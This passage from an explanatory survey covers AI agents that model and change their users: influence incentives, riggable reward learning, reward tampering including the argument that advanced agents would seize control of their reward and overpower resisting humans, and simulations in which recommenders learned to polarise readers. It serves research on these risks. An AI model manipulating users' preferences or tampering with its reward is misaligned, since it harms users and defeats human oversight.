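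The difference matters for the reader who avoids murder stories. Suppose the program thinks it equally likely that she likes crime stories and that she doesn't, and expects her to click on one with probability 0.8 if she does and 0.2 if she doesn't. When she skips one, the probability that she likes them falls to 0.2. Now suppose that half of all crime lovers never click because they know a click would fill their page with murders. A crime lover then skips the story with probability 0.6, and a skip lowers the probability that she likes crime stories only to 0.43. A program with this second model could also predict that she will start clicking again if it stops filling her page with murders, a prediction it could not justify from a lower click rate among crime lovers alone.

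Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi use the tiger game to show what an agent loses by ignoring another agent. A tiger is behind one of two doors and a prize is behind the other. The payoff is 10 for the prize, −100 for the tiger and −1 for listening, which identifies the tiger's side correctly 85% of the time. A lone player who hears two growls from the left is 97% sure the tiger is there, so opening the right door has an average payoff of 6.7. Suppose another player opens a door on one turn in five, and the tiger then moves to a random side. If the first player treats these moves as noise at a fixed level, two growls make it only 95% sure, and the average payoff falls to 4.8. An explicit model of the other player would let the first one learn when a door is likely to be opened, which treating the moves as noise does not allow.

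The framework assumes that agents cannot observe or directly manipulate each other's models, so the program can alter the reader's beliefs only indirectly, by what it shows her. It may still have preferences about those beliefs, because the definition lets an agent's reward depend on what the other agent believes. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* notes, however, that usually only the physical state matters.

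### Users who teach by their choices

Some users choose their actions to teach the agent what they want, like the human who made one paperclip and one staple. Jaime Fisac and colleagues built this into the assistance game in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017). The human in their model is pedagogic, meaning that she picks actions partly to show the robot what she wants, and the robot is pragmatic, meaning that it interprets her actions assuming that she does this. People interpret speech in a similar way. A host who hears that some of the guests have arrived concludes that others haven't, because the speaker would otherwise have said "all". The one-round method of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac computes a pedagogic-pragmatic solution for a robot that gets a single move in reply.

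*Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (2022) tested teaching and interpretation separately, with artificial agents in both roles. The score was the share of demonstrations whose goal the learner identified, multiplied by the share of goals it could reach. With 100 demonstrations per goal, an ordinary teacher and a literal learner scored 0.15. Replacing only the learner with a pragmatic one raised the score to 0.52, and adding a pedagogic teacher raised it to 0.62. Most of the improvement therefore came from changing the learner alone. "Pragmatic" had a different sense here, because the learner was rewarded for being able to recognise its own goal from its own behaviour and did not have to reason about the teacher's intentions.

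An agent is mistaken to treat its user's behaviour as teaching if she isn't trying to teach it, as with the block-building robot whose users built as if they were alone. An agent with a nested model also has to judge how many levels its user reasons through. This number may differ between people, and may change once a person is used to the agent.

### Users who mislead their own agents

A user who is teaching her agent wants it to believe the truth about her. But *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) shows that some users do better when their agents are wrong about them, even though the agents work on their behalf. The paper studies people who use learning agents to compete with one another, as advertisers do when software bids for them. Each user tells her agent something about herself, such as her costs, and the agents then play against each other many times,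 using methods that keep regret low.

In one of their games, two firms sell the same product, and each firm's agent decides how much to produce. If the firms produce q₁ and q₂, the price is 1 − q₁ − q₂. Each unit really costs either firm ½. If the firms report costs of x₁ and x₂, the average behaviour of the agents converges to the equilibrium for those reports. When both produce something, this is

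q₁ = (1 + x₂ − 2x₁)/3 and q₂ = (1 + x₁ − 2x₂)/3

| Costs reported by firms 1 and 2 | Quantities | Price | True profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ½ and ½ | 1/6 and 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/36 and 1/36 |
| 3/8 and ½ | 1/4 and 1/8 | 5/8 | 1/32 and 1/64 |
| 2/5 and 2/5 | 1/5 and 1/5 | 3/5 | 1/50 and 1/50 |

If firm 1 reports 3/8, its agent produces more than it would given the true cost. The price falls, firm 2's agent learns to produce less, and firm 1 earns a higher profit. Firm 2 can do the same. Once both report 2/5, neither gains by changing its report, but each earns less than if both had been honest, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

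Firm 1 and its agent both aim for profit. The agent compares its profit with what the best fixed quantity would have earned, given what the other agent actually produced, and ignores how the other agent would have responded to a different quantity. The firm understands that response and exploits it with a false report. Similarly, the recommender's regret after a year of science did not account for how the user would have responded to different recommendations.

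False reports don't always leave users worse off. In another of Kolumbus and Nisan's games, both users misreport and both do better than they would with honest reports. In a third group of games, their payoffs are the same as if they had been honest. Bidding agents can also reverse the usual incentives in an auction. In a second-price auction, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, people who bid for themselves can do no better than bid what the item is worth to them. In a first-price auction, they have a reason to bid lower. Kolumbus and Nisan found in related work that users of bidding agents gain by misreporting in the second-price auction and prefer to be truthful in the first-price auction.

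This assumes that users understand the game and that the agents play long enough for their behaviour to stabilise. Many real users will simply enter their true costs. But when behaviour is ambiguous, a designer can't rely on asking the user directly, because the user may choose an answer for its effect on a game with somebody else.

### Learning to cooperate over many rounds

A user and an assistant that want the same thing still have to work out what the user's signals mean. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study how well the two can do if they have to learn this as they interact.

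In their version, the game lasts T rounds. In each round, the human sees her current preference θ and takes an action. The assistant sees the action but not the preference, and responds. Both then receive the same reward, between 0 and 1. The preference can change from round to round, but the sequence is fixed before play begins. The assistant learns the reward for its own response but not what other responses would have earned.

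Assistance regret compares the two players with the best pair of fixed policies in hindsight. The human's policy assigns an action to each preference, and the assistant's assigns a response to each human action. For a number α between 0 and 1,

α-regret = α × (total reward of the best pair) − (total reward that the players earned)

With α = 1, this is the usual comparison with the best pair. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.632. If the best pair would have earned 1,000 points, the standard is 632 points. They give both players algorithms whose regret against this standard grows no faster than T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors. The average regret per round shrinks towards zero, so in the long run the players earn at least 63% of what the best pair would have earned.

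The assistant keeps a separate learner for each action the human can take. When she takes an action, the learner for that action picks the response and learns from the reward. The human does most of the work. She keeps calculating which pair of policies would have been best so far and plays her half of it, as if the assistant were already playing the other half. She changes her policy only rarely, so that the assistant has time to adapt.

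If the two agree beforehand on a code in which a sequence of her actions specifies a new policy for the assistant, the assistant can switch at once instead of finding the policy by trial and error. Regret then grows as √T, again ignoring logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can improve on that rate. Over 10,000 rounds, T^(3/4) is 1,000 and √T is 100, or 0.1 and 0.01 per round. It is not known whether players without a code can match the √T rate.

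These rates become informative only after a very large number of rounds. With ten actions each, the first bound contains the term 100 × T^(3/4), ignoring a logarithm and an unstated constant. If that constant is 1, the term exceeds T, the most the players could lose, until they have played a hundred million rounds. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues say that the dependence on the number of actions may be looser than necessary. The human's algorithm is a bigger obstacle, since it is hard to imagine a person running it.

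The factor of 63% comes from the difficulty of the calculation. Suppose a reader has twenty buttons, and the program can answer each with one of 200 ready-made newsletters, each of which suits some of her moods. The buttons have no fixed meaning, so the reader and the program do best by choosing the twenty newsletters that together suit the most moods. This is the maximum coverage problem, and there are about 10²⁷ ways to choose. Guaranteeing more than 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best coverage is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would give fast methods for many problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

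Ananthakrishnan and colleagues extend this to learning. They show a limit on algorithms whose running time per round is polynomial in the size of the game, and whose regret is polynomial in that size and below T^c for some c < 1. No such algorithm can guarantee a share larger than 1 − 1/e unless two classes of problems, RP and NP, are equal, which few computer scientists believe. This limit applies to guarantees that must hold for every game. In a small game, such as one with two buttons and ten newsletters, the program can check all 45 pairs.

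### Preferences chosen to defeat both players

The guarantees hold only if the sequence of preferences is fixed in advance. If an adversary can choose each preference after seeing how the players have behaved, the players can lose a constant amount per round forever. In one example, there are three preferences and two signals. The assistant earns 1 point if it names the human's current preference and 0 otherwise, and the human's signal affects the score only through the assistant's choice.

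1. After T rounds, one of the three preferences has come up at most T/3 times. A pair of policies that ignores it and gives each of the others its own signal would have earned at least 2T/3.
2. For the players to get a preference across more than half the time, there must be a signal to which the assistant responds with that preference more than half the time. Each signal can do this for only one preference, so two signals can serve at most two.
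3. In every round, therefore, at least one preference gets across at most half the time. The adversary knows how both players choose and picks that one, so they earn at most T/2 on average.

The regret is at least 2T/3 − T/2 = T/6. Over 600 rounds, the best pair would have earned at least 400 points, while the players can expect at most 300. Practice doesn't help, because the adversary adjusts to whatever they have learned.

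This lower bound uses the full standard, with α = 1. Under the 63% standard, the same argument fails for three preferences because 63% of 2T/3 is less than T/2. It first works with five preferences and four signals, where 63.2% of 4T/5 is just over T/2.

The lower bound assumes an adversarial sequence of tastes, so it doesn't show that agents can't learn to serve ordinary people who change. A reader whose tastes drift, or who comes to like what the program sends her, isn't choosing each day's taste to be the one the program understands worst. The positive results don't cover her either, because they assume that nothing the players do affects her later preferences. Whether an agent can learn to serve her depends on how she changes.

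### Agents that model how a user's skill develops

A coach, like the English tutor, is supposed to change its user, and a fixed test can show whether it has. An assistant that corrects every mistake a trainee pilot makes will get her round the course, but she may learn little from it. In *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) therefore give the coach and the learner different rewards. The learner's reward is how well the task goes with the coach's help. The coach's reward is the learner's expected performance from that point on if the coach never helped again.

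The coach can't observe the learner's skill directly, so it keeps a belief about it that it updates from her performance. It trains on simulated learners, who are Boltzmann-rational with a rationality parameter that rises with skill. After a success, a simulated learner can move up or down a skill level. Moving up is most likely for novices, and moving down becomes less likely as skill grows. She can also move up after a failure, which is most likely for skilled learners. The coach therefore has a reason to help beginners succeed and to let skilled learners make mistakes.

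The coach acts by mixing its commands with the learner's. If λ is the level of help, the drone carries out

λ × (expert's command) + (1 − λ) × (learner's command)

Reinforcement learning sets λ from moment to moment, separately for each control. Estimating at every step how well the learner would do alone would be slow, so in training the coach earns a reward whenever the learner's simulated skill rises. Wang and colleagues prove that this reward serves the original aim if more skilled learners do better alone and if, at every skill level, the coach makes improvement at least as likely as the alternatives would.

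In the test of the coach, 33 people flew in a drone-racing simulator, eleven with each of three coaches. Each person flew two laps alone, trained with a coach for fifteen laps (about forty minutes), and then flew two more laps alone.

| Coach | Reduction in lap time | Reduction in failures per lap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained to build the learner's skill | 27.9% | 3.52 |
| Reduces its help on a fixed schedule | 11.3% | 2.00 |
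| Corrects the learner as little as safety and success allow | 6.2% | 1.11 |

People with the first coach improved by a statistically significant amount on both measures. Wang and colleagues also claim significant gains over the other two coaches, but the p-values for those comparisons are between 0.09 and 0.16, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The results favour their coach but don't establish that it is better. The second test came at the end of the same session, so it didn't measure how much of the skill lasted. The pilots controlled only roll and yaw, and software handled the rest.

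Wang and colleagues argue that coaching has to be a non-cooperative game, because a learner is happy to rely on the coach while the coach wants her to manage alone. This seems too strong for someone who signed up to become a better pilot. She also cares about her later flights, so an assistance game with a long enough horizon could represent both of them. A non-cooperative game does fit a learner who would take all the help on offer, but in that case the designer, not the learner, has decided that her independence matters more than her lap time today.

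## When does an agent gain by changing its user?

The drone coach changes its learner because its designers reward it for doing so. The article recommender changes its reader's tastes, although nobody asked it to, because a reader who has come to like politics gives higher ratings. Before building an agent, a designer would want to know whether it could gain by changing its user. A causal diagram can show whether such a gain is possible, and a numerical model can show whether it is large enough to matter.

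### Following the arrows

A causal influence diagram shows a decision problem, with a node for each variable and arrows from causes to effects. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses these diagrams to work out which behaviour benefits a system when its training rewards a given objective. One node is the agent's decision, which can be the choice of a whole policy. One or more utility nodes represent what the agent tries to maximise, and the remaining nodes describe the world. An arrow from a variable to the decision means that the agent knows the variable's value when it decides.

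For a recommender paid by clicks, the arrows are:

- from the user's original opinions to the program's model of them, and from that model to the posts it shows;
- from the original opinions and the posts to the opinions the user holds afterwards;
- from the posts and those later opinions to clicks, which are the utility.

An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if it gains utility by way of its effect on X. To define this exactly, take some other decision d that the agent could have made, and let X_d be the value X would then have had. U(X_d) is the utility when the agent keeps its actual decision but X takes the value X_d. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy and given what the agent observes,

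E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U]

for some d. Suppose the recommender chooses between a political front page, which makes the reader indignant, and a science page, which leaves her calm. Her clicks depend on the page and on her mood:

| | If she is calm | If she is indignant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Political page | 3 clicks | 6 clicks |
| Science page | 4 clicks | 4 clicks |

The program shows the user the political page and gets 6 clicks. If she saw the same page in the mood that the science page would have left her in, she would click 3 times, so the program has an instrumental control incentive on her mood. If she clicked 6 times on the political page in either mood, the program would have no such incentive, although the page would upset her just as much.

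Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on X exactly when a directed path runs from the decision to a utility node through X. In the recommender's diagram, only the later opinions and the clicks lie on such a path. The original opinions affect the clicks, and the program would gain if it could choose those opinions, but no arrow leads to them from the posts.

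An incentive requires a path, whatever the numbers are. A path shows that some set of numbers would create an incentive, but the real numbers may not. The test also doesn't measure how strong the incentive is, and it requires the designer to know which arrows belong in the diagram. For the recommender rewarded for clicks, Everitt and colleagues suggest one way the incentive could be real: emotional users may be easier to predict, so the program could raise its click rate with posts that stir up strong emotions.

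### A user with more than one reward function

To find out whether influence pays, a designer needs a model of how the user changes and of how she would evaluate things before and after. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the MDP for this purpose. Their dynamic reward MDP (DR-MDP) consists of

- a set of states S and a set of actions A, as in an ordinary MDP;
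- a set Θ of cognitive states, where each θ covers everything in the user that affects how she evaluates outcomes, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions;
- transition probabilities T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), so that an action can change the user as well as the world;
- a reward function R_θ(s, a, s′) for each θ.

An ordinary MDP can include the reader's tastes in its state, but its reward function then gives each event only one value. In a DR-MDP, January's reader and December's reader can each evaluate the whole year, and they may disagree about it. The model doesn't determine whose evaluation the agent should use. A recommender that learns to maximise its total clicks or ratings has in effect chosen the user's evaluation at each moment:

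Σₜ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

Carroll and colleagues call this the real-time reward.

To say that an agent has influenced someone, we need to know what would have happened without it. Carroll and colleagues use an inaction policy, under which the agent always does nothing. This policy gives each possible sequence of cognitive states a certain probability. Another policy π influences the user if it gives these sequences different probabilities. There is an influence incentive if every optimal policy π* does this, that is, if for every such π*

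P(θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_{H−1} | π*) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_{H−1} | inaction)

where H is the horizon.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Carroll and colleagues' main example is an AI system that can show a man named Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or keeps him one. Doing nothing returns him to his ordinary self. Bob's evaluation of each action depends on which of the two he is at the time:

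| | Show conspiracy theories | Do nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary Bob | −100 | 10 |
| Bob the conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

Bob starts as his ordinary self, so the first exposure yields −100 and each later one yields 100. Over H steps, constant exposure yields a total of 100(H − 2), compared with 10H for inaction.

| Steps | Always show conspiracy theories | Always do nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
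| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

Influencing the user therefore produces a net gain from the third step onward. With any horizon of three steps or more, the system does best to start at once, because each step of delay reduces that gain by 90.

One might object that if Bob really dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, he should evaluate the first exposure at far worse than −100, and at worse still when more of his future is at stake. Carroll and colleagues answer that the Bob who has become a conspiracy theorist could then raise his figures too, and the escalation would never end. The total of 100 after three steps is also odd, since it adds one number from a Bob who would evaluate the three exposures at −300 to two numbers from a Bob who would evaluate them at 300. Adding them assumes that both Bobs use the same scale, which the ratings and clicks that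 a recommender collects cannot confirm.

An incentive to influence the user can be benign. In an appendix, Carroll and colleagues give a second example, in which an AI personal trainer can nudge a user named Diana to get off the couch. While she is tired, she rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once she has energy, she rates the nudge at 100. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana but the other system to leave Bob alone. The two DR-MDPs are identical, so the reason for the difference isn't in the model.

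### When influence pays in the long run

Bob's case depends on particular numbers, but Carroll and colleagues also prove a general result, their Theorem 1. It covers finite DR-MDPs that meet these conditions:

1. The user has two possible cognitive states, θ_old and θ_new, and starts in θ_old.
2. All transitions are deterministic.
3. She reaches θ_new only if the agent takes a particular influence action in a particular state, which it is able to reach.
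4. Once in θ_new, she can't go back.

Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the average real-time reward per step that policy π earns over an infinite horizon, starting from state s with the user in θ. Let s₀ be the starting state and s_new the state just after the influence action. The theorem says that if some policy π satisfies

r̄(π, s_new, θ_new) − max r̄(π′, s₀, θ_old) > ε

for a positive ε, where the maximum is over all policies π′ that never change the user, then there is an influence incentive at every sufficiently long horizon. In words, if the agent can earn more per step from the changed user than it could ever earn from the unchanged one, then changing her pays in the end.

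Changing the user takes a limited number of steps, so the agent loses only a limited amount of reward, but the total gain afterwards grows with the number of steps that remain. If Bob could not recover from his conversion, the average reward would be 100 per step with influence and 10 without, a gap of 90. The first exposure leaves the system 110 behind, and at 90 per step it makes up that loss during the third step.

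The theorem's conditions are strict, and neither example meets them. Bob recovers when the system does nothing, and the recommender's reader gains a taste for politics only a tenth of a point at a time. The same arithmetic still applies to both. Some kinds of influence increase the agent's reward within a single step, so a short horizon isn't necessarily safe, and the theorem describes only part of the relation between horizon and influence.

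### Side effects and restraint

An agent can have an influence incentive without having an instrumental control incentive, because Carroll and colleagues count side effects as influence incentives, while Everitt and colleagues exclude them from instrumental control incentives. Carroll and colleagues give the example of an agent rewarded only for acting at random. Its random actions may change the user, although it gains nothing from the change.

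| Recommender | Instrumental control incentive on the reader's tastes or trust | Influence incentive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paid by ratings, and sends politics because her ratings will rise | Yes | Yes |
| Paid for the variety of topics it sends, which happens to broaden her tastes | No | Yes |
| Paid by clicks, and sends ordinary news because clickbait would cost it her trust | Yes | No |

Carroll and colleagues describe their definition as the broader one, but the last row is an exception. The recommender in that row gains from its effect on the user's trust, because it would lose clicks if her trust fell to the level that clickbait would have produced. But if sending ordinary news counts as inaction, the recommender isn't influencing her under their definition.

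Doing nothing is hard to define for a program whose job is to fill a page. In an example about clickbait, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as inaction and admit that this is somewhat arbitrary. If inaction for the article recommender meant choosing between science and politics by a coin toss each morning, the reader's rating for politics would rise by about 0.05 a day without any plan behind it. Measured against that baseline, a program that sent only science would also be influencing her, because it would keep her taste from changing.

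### Learning processes that an agent can steer

So far, the agent has maximised whatever reward the user gave it. An agent like Dewey's instead treats its history as evidence about what the user wants, but it may still have the same problem, because its own actions are part of that history. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn a reward function and pursue it at the same time. It defines a learning process as a rule P(R | h) that assigns probabilities to reward functions R after a complete history h.

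In the running example, a child will become a banker or a doctor and asks one parent which it should be, and the parent's answer settles the question. Banking is easier, so it is worth 10 to a child who has learned to want it, while medicine is worth only 1 to a child who has learned to want that. The kind of learning involved depends on what the child expects the parents to say.

| What the child expects | The learning process is | Why |
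| --- | --- | --- |
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Uninfluenceable | Both parents would reveal the same fact |
| Each parent's answer is a separate coin toss | Unriggable but influenceable | The odds are even with either parent, but the answers may differ |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Riggable | The child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask |

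A process is uninfluenceable if the environment alone determines which reward function is right, so that the agent can only find out which environment it is in. In symbols,

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

where the sum runs over the possible environments μ. This is ordinary Bayesian learning. A process is unriggable if the average of the reward functions that the agent might end up with is the same whatever policy it follows. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. A process that isn't unriggable is riggable, and the agent can then push its learning towards a reward function that is easier to satisfy.

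An agent can abuse an unriggable process too. Suppose a coin toss decides which side a chess program plays and whether its goal is for white or black to win. Normally the goal is for its own side to win, but before the toss the program can reverse which goal each result will give it, without changing which side it will play. Either way, there is an even chance that its goal will be for white to win, so the process is unriggable. But the program gains by reversing the goal, because losing a chess game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

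A riggable process can lead an agent to choose an action that is worse under every one of its reward functions. Suppose the mother will say banker, the father will say doctor, and asking the mother costs 1 point under both reward functions. The child still asks her, because that brings 10 − 1 = 9 points and asking the father would bring only 1. Yet whether the child wanted to be a banker or a doctor, asking the father would have been one point better. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never accepts a certain loss of this kind, and that for every riggable process, some relabelling of its reward functions would lead the agent to accept one.

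They then turned the example into a small grid world, with money in one square, a stethoscope in another and a parent in each of two more. Each move reduced the reward by 0.1. The agent used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience. It gave each career a probability of one half until it asked a parent. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the agent learned not to ask and went straight for the money. Its reward function, which still weighted the two careers equally, valued this at 4.9 after the deduction for the move. By the parents' standard, going straight for the money was worth −0.1, and going straight for the stethoscope would have been worth 0.9. The agent had every reason to expect the answer "doctor", but that answer would change its reward function only if it asked.

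The article recommender would have a riggable process if it took the reader's answer to a survey in December as the truth about what she wanted all year. It could send her politics every morning so that she would answer "politics", and then get credit for having given her what she wanted all year. An assistance game rules this out only by assuming that her wants are fixed. If they do change, a robot that makes this assumption will mistake the change for new information about what she wanted all along.

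Armstrong and colleagues add that a learning process which people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. This complicates any plan to correct an agent later, because if a user's correction can change the goal the agent is supposed to pursue, the agent may gain by influencing which corrections she makes.

### Agents that take over their own reward

The agents in these examples affect their reward through the user's tastes or answers. A more capable agent might interfere with the reward signal directly. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, in *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning*, use causal influence diagrams to study when an agent has an instrumental goal to do so. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would be expected to, given a few assumptions.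 Applied to the article recommender, the argument needs these premises:

1. The program makes plans, and it learns what its goal is from the rewards it receives.
2. It is good enough at forming hypotheses to think of two explanations for its rewards. Either they depend on how much the reader liked the article, or they depend on the number stored in the ratings database.
3. It has no strong built-in bias towards the first explanation. Both fit everything it has seen.
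4. Testing them is cheap. The program can change one stored rating and see what reward it gets.
5. Its actions are varied enough that some way of controlling the number exists.
6. If people try to stop it, it will probably win, as long as winning is possible.

Cohen and colleagues point out that no observation can refute the second explanation, because the reward always matches the stored number. Punishing the program for tampering doesn't help, because the punishment is also a low stored number. But the first explanation is refuted the first time the program changes a rating and receives the higher reward.

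A rough calculation shows why the fourth premise matters. Suppose the reader rates every article 6, and the program must give up one day's article to try writing a 10 into the database. If only her enjoyment counts, the program loses 6 points. If only the stored number counts, it can write in a 10 every day and gain 4 × 365 = 1,460 points over the year. The test is therefore worthwhile if the program assigns a probability above about 0.4% to the explanation that only the stored number counts.

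The last two premises make the conclusion drastic. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?*, a summary of the paper, notes that an agent limited to a few simple actions might have no way to interfere, while internet access could allow many complex ones. It adds that people trying to beat such an agent would do no better than people playing Go against AlphaGo. In an article for The Conversation, *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, Cohen and Hutter conclude that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would probably be incompatible with the survival of humanity.

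The third premise is open to doubt. Before any tampering, the data support both explanations equally, so the program's choice between them depends on its prior, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of separating what people want from how they choose. A strong enough prior in favour of the first explanation would block the argument. With these numbers, the program would have to start out more than 99.6% sure of that explanation, and a longer life or a larger possible gain would raise the threshold. Nobody has shown how to give a general-purpose system such a prior about something as vague as a reader's enjoyment.

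Alex Turner raises a deeper objection, to the first premise, in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He argues that people wrongly expect trained systems to seek reward. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. Such a recommender would prefer a 10 in the database from a reader who had read nothing to a reader enjoying an article and recording no rating. Turner doesn't expect training to produce such agents. In the methods he considers, reward is a number that the training procedure uses to adjust a neural network, making whatever the network just did more or less likely. If a network has sent thousands of articles and never altered the database, training has not reinforced tampering, and the network may not represent reward.

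Turner later added a note that the essay concerns model-free policy-gradient methods, such as PPO, which adjust a policy directly and don't plan with a model of the world. Cohen and colleagues are writing about an agent that plans and is uncertain what its reward depends on, so both claims could be true. The remaining disagreement is about which description will fit advanced systems. A network shaped by training in the way Turner describes might still learn to plan and learn that ratings matter, but that doesn't mean it would want ratings for their own sake.

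Turner's objection is much less reassuring about the program that sends politics all year. That program doesn't need to tamper with the database, and it would behave the same under either explanation of its rewards, because a reader who has come to love politics really does enjoy it. The program doesn't need to pursue reward either. If sending politics earned high ratings in training, training may have reinforced the habit.

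### Incentives, tendencies and intentions

An influence incentive is a property of an objective in an environment, so we can show that Bob's system has one by comparing sums, even if nobody ever builds it. We find a learned tendency by watching what a particular trained system does. The two often differ because training may not find the best policy. A recommender that sent politics once, got a 5 and went back to science has the same incentive as one that sends politics every day, but it never learned that her rating would rise. A system can also have the tendency without gaining from it, for example if a bug makes it send politics and the reader happens to acquire the taste. We therefore need experiments to find out whether real systems learn to influence their users.

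Intention also requires that the agent act because of the effect. Max Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2015) test which variables an agent intends to control by hypothetically deleting parts of an influence diagram. Everitt and colleagues consider this test more refined than their own concept but not properly formalised.

The political front page shows the difference. If it could no longer make the reader indignant, it would get 3 clicks and the science page would get 4, so the program would show the science page instead. Her indignation is therefore the reason it shows the political page. If a calm reader would click on the political page 5 times, the program would still gain a click from upsetting her, so the instrumental control incentive would remain. But it would show the page even if she stayed calm, so upsetting her would no longer be the reason.

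This test assumes that the program chooses the best page given how things work, which a trained program may not do. Suppose the reader's taste for politics stopped growing and stayed at 5 for good. A program that plans with an accurate model of her would switch to science the next morning. A program that had only learned the habit of sending politics would keep sending it until further training changed it, even though the habit had formed because it changed readers. Both programs would have sent her the same articles up to that day, so she couldn't have told from her page which one she had.

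## Have learning systems been seen to influence their users in this way?

In simulations, yes. Researchers have trained recommenders and chatbots that learned to influence simulated users because it paid. The evidence about real people is patchier. Several studies show that a system affects people, or that people reward it for doing so, but few also show that this is why the system behaves as it does. A case supports the theory of influence incentives only if it passes three tests:

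- influence: the system changes its users, or exploits a weakness they already have;
- payoff: doing so raises the score that the system's training aims to increase;
- selection: training produced the behaviour because of that payoff.

Selection is the hardest to establish, because a habit that raises a system's score may have arisen for some other reason. A chatbot might flatter people only because it learned from a lot of flattering text. To test the article recommender, a designer could retrain it on a reader whose tastes never change. If it still sent her politics articles every morning, its effect on her tastes could not be the reason.

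### Learners that change their own data

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether a learner that was supposed to be short-sighted could still learn to change the data it would see later. One of their experiments is a game without users. At each step an agent cooperates or defects, and its reward also depends on what it did the step before:

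| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defected last time | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | ½ | 0 |

Each defection gains the agent half a point immediately but loses it a full point at the next step. An agent that maximizes only its current reward should therefore defect every time, although it would earn more overall by always cooperating. Simple learners with a horizon of one step almost always defected, as intended.

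Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the agents often cooperated. Each agent still learned only from its immediate reward, but those that happened to cooperate had higher scores when the procedure compared the agents, so it copied the cooperators.

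Krueger and colleagues tried a remedy that also tests this explanation. They moved the learners between copies of the game at every step, so the benefit of a learner's cooperation went to whichever learner came next. Cooperation fell almost to its original level, except in some small populations with very frequent comparisons, where it stayed as high as 20%. The game therefore passes the payoff and selection tests, but it has no user to influence.

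Q-learning sometimes failed even without a population. In three runs out of five, an agent with a one-step horizon kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. It usually repeated its last action, so it mostly cooperated after cooperating, for a reward of 0, and defected after defecting, for a reward of −½. This made cooperation look better than it was. A designer can't rule out this behaviour just by giving the agent a one-step horizon.

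Their other main experiment is a toy news recommender that predicts which article a user will click. Whenever it puts an article at the top of the page, the user's interest in that topic grows, and users who aren't interested in the top article become less likely to return. Over 20 trials, population-based training made the predictions more accurate but also changed the users' interests faster and further. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left.

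A more accurate recommender might change its users more even if nothing had selected for that, so the fairer comparison is between recommenders of equal accuracy. Above 60% accuracy, population-based training produced more change than ordinary training, and below 60% it produced less. This is some evidence of selection, but the check used in the game, moving the learners between copies, did not work well here. The experiment also can't show that news changes people, because Krueger and colleagues wrote that effect into the simulation.

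### A recommender that polarises its readers first

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) had a Q-learning program recommend 30 articles to each simulated reader, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The program earned a point for every click. A strongly left-wing reader, for example, started with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other sources. Every right-wing article she received raised her chance of clicking on left-wing ones, up to a maximum of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this effect on studies in which exposure to opposing views on social media increased polarisation, but they greatly simplified it.

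The program might exploit this to get more clicks. Suppose each right-wing article multiplies her chance of clicking on left-wing ones by 1.1. Thirty left-wing articles would get 12 clicks on average. If the program sends seven right-wing articles first, her chance reaches the maximum and the average rises to about 18.

The program learned a policy with three phases. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it tried out left-wing and centrist articles to identify the reader's political leaning. In the second quarter, it mostly sent left-wing readers right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked on. In the second half, it sent them left-wing articles, which they clicked on more often. Right-wing readers got the reverse. The program followed the same policy with four readers who were not in its training data.

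The simulation also included a centrist reader, whose tastes the articles could not change. The program sent that reader articles that matched those tastes. This comes close to the retraining experiment for the article recommender, and it is good evidence of selection, because the program sent many opposing articles only to readers they influenced.

It is less clear how much the program gained by polarising people. A crude rule that sent random articles for the first third of the session, and then kept to the source with the most clicks per article, got a similar total number of clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, since the program kept learning to polarise people even though this was hardly necessary. But the result may also mean that deliberate polarisation gained few more clicks than the polarisation that random articles cause by accident. As in the toy news recommender, the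 simulation assumes that articles can influence users.

### Chatbots that train on approval

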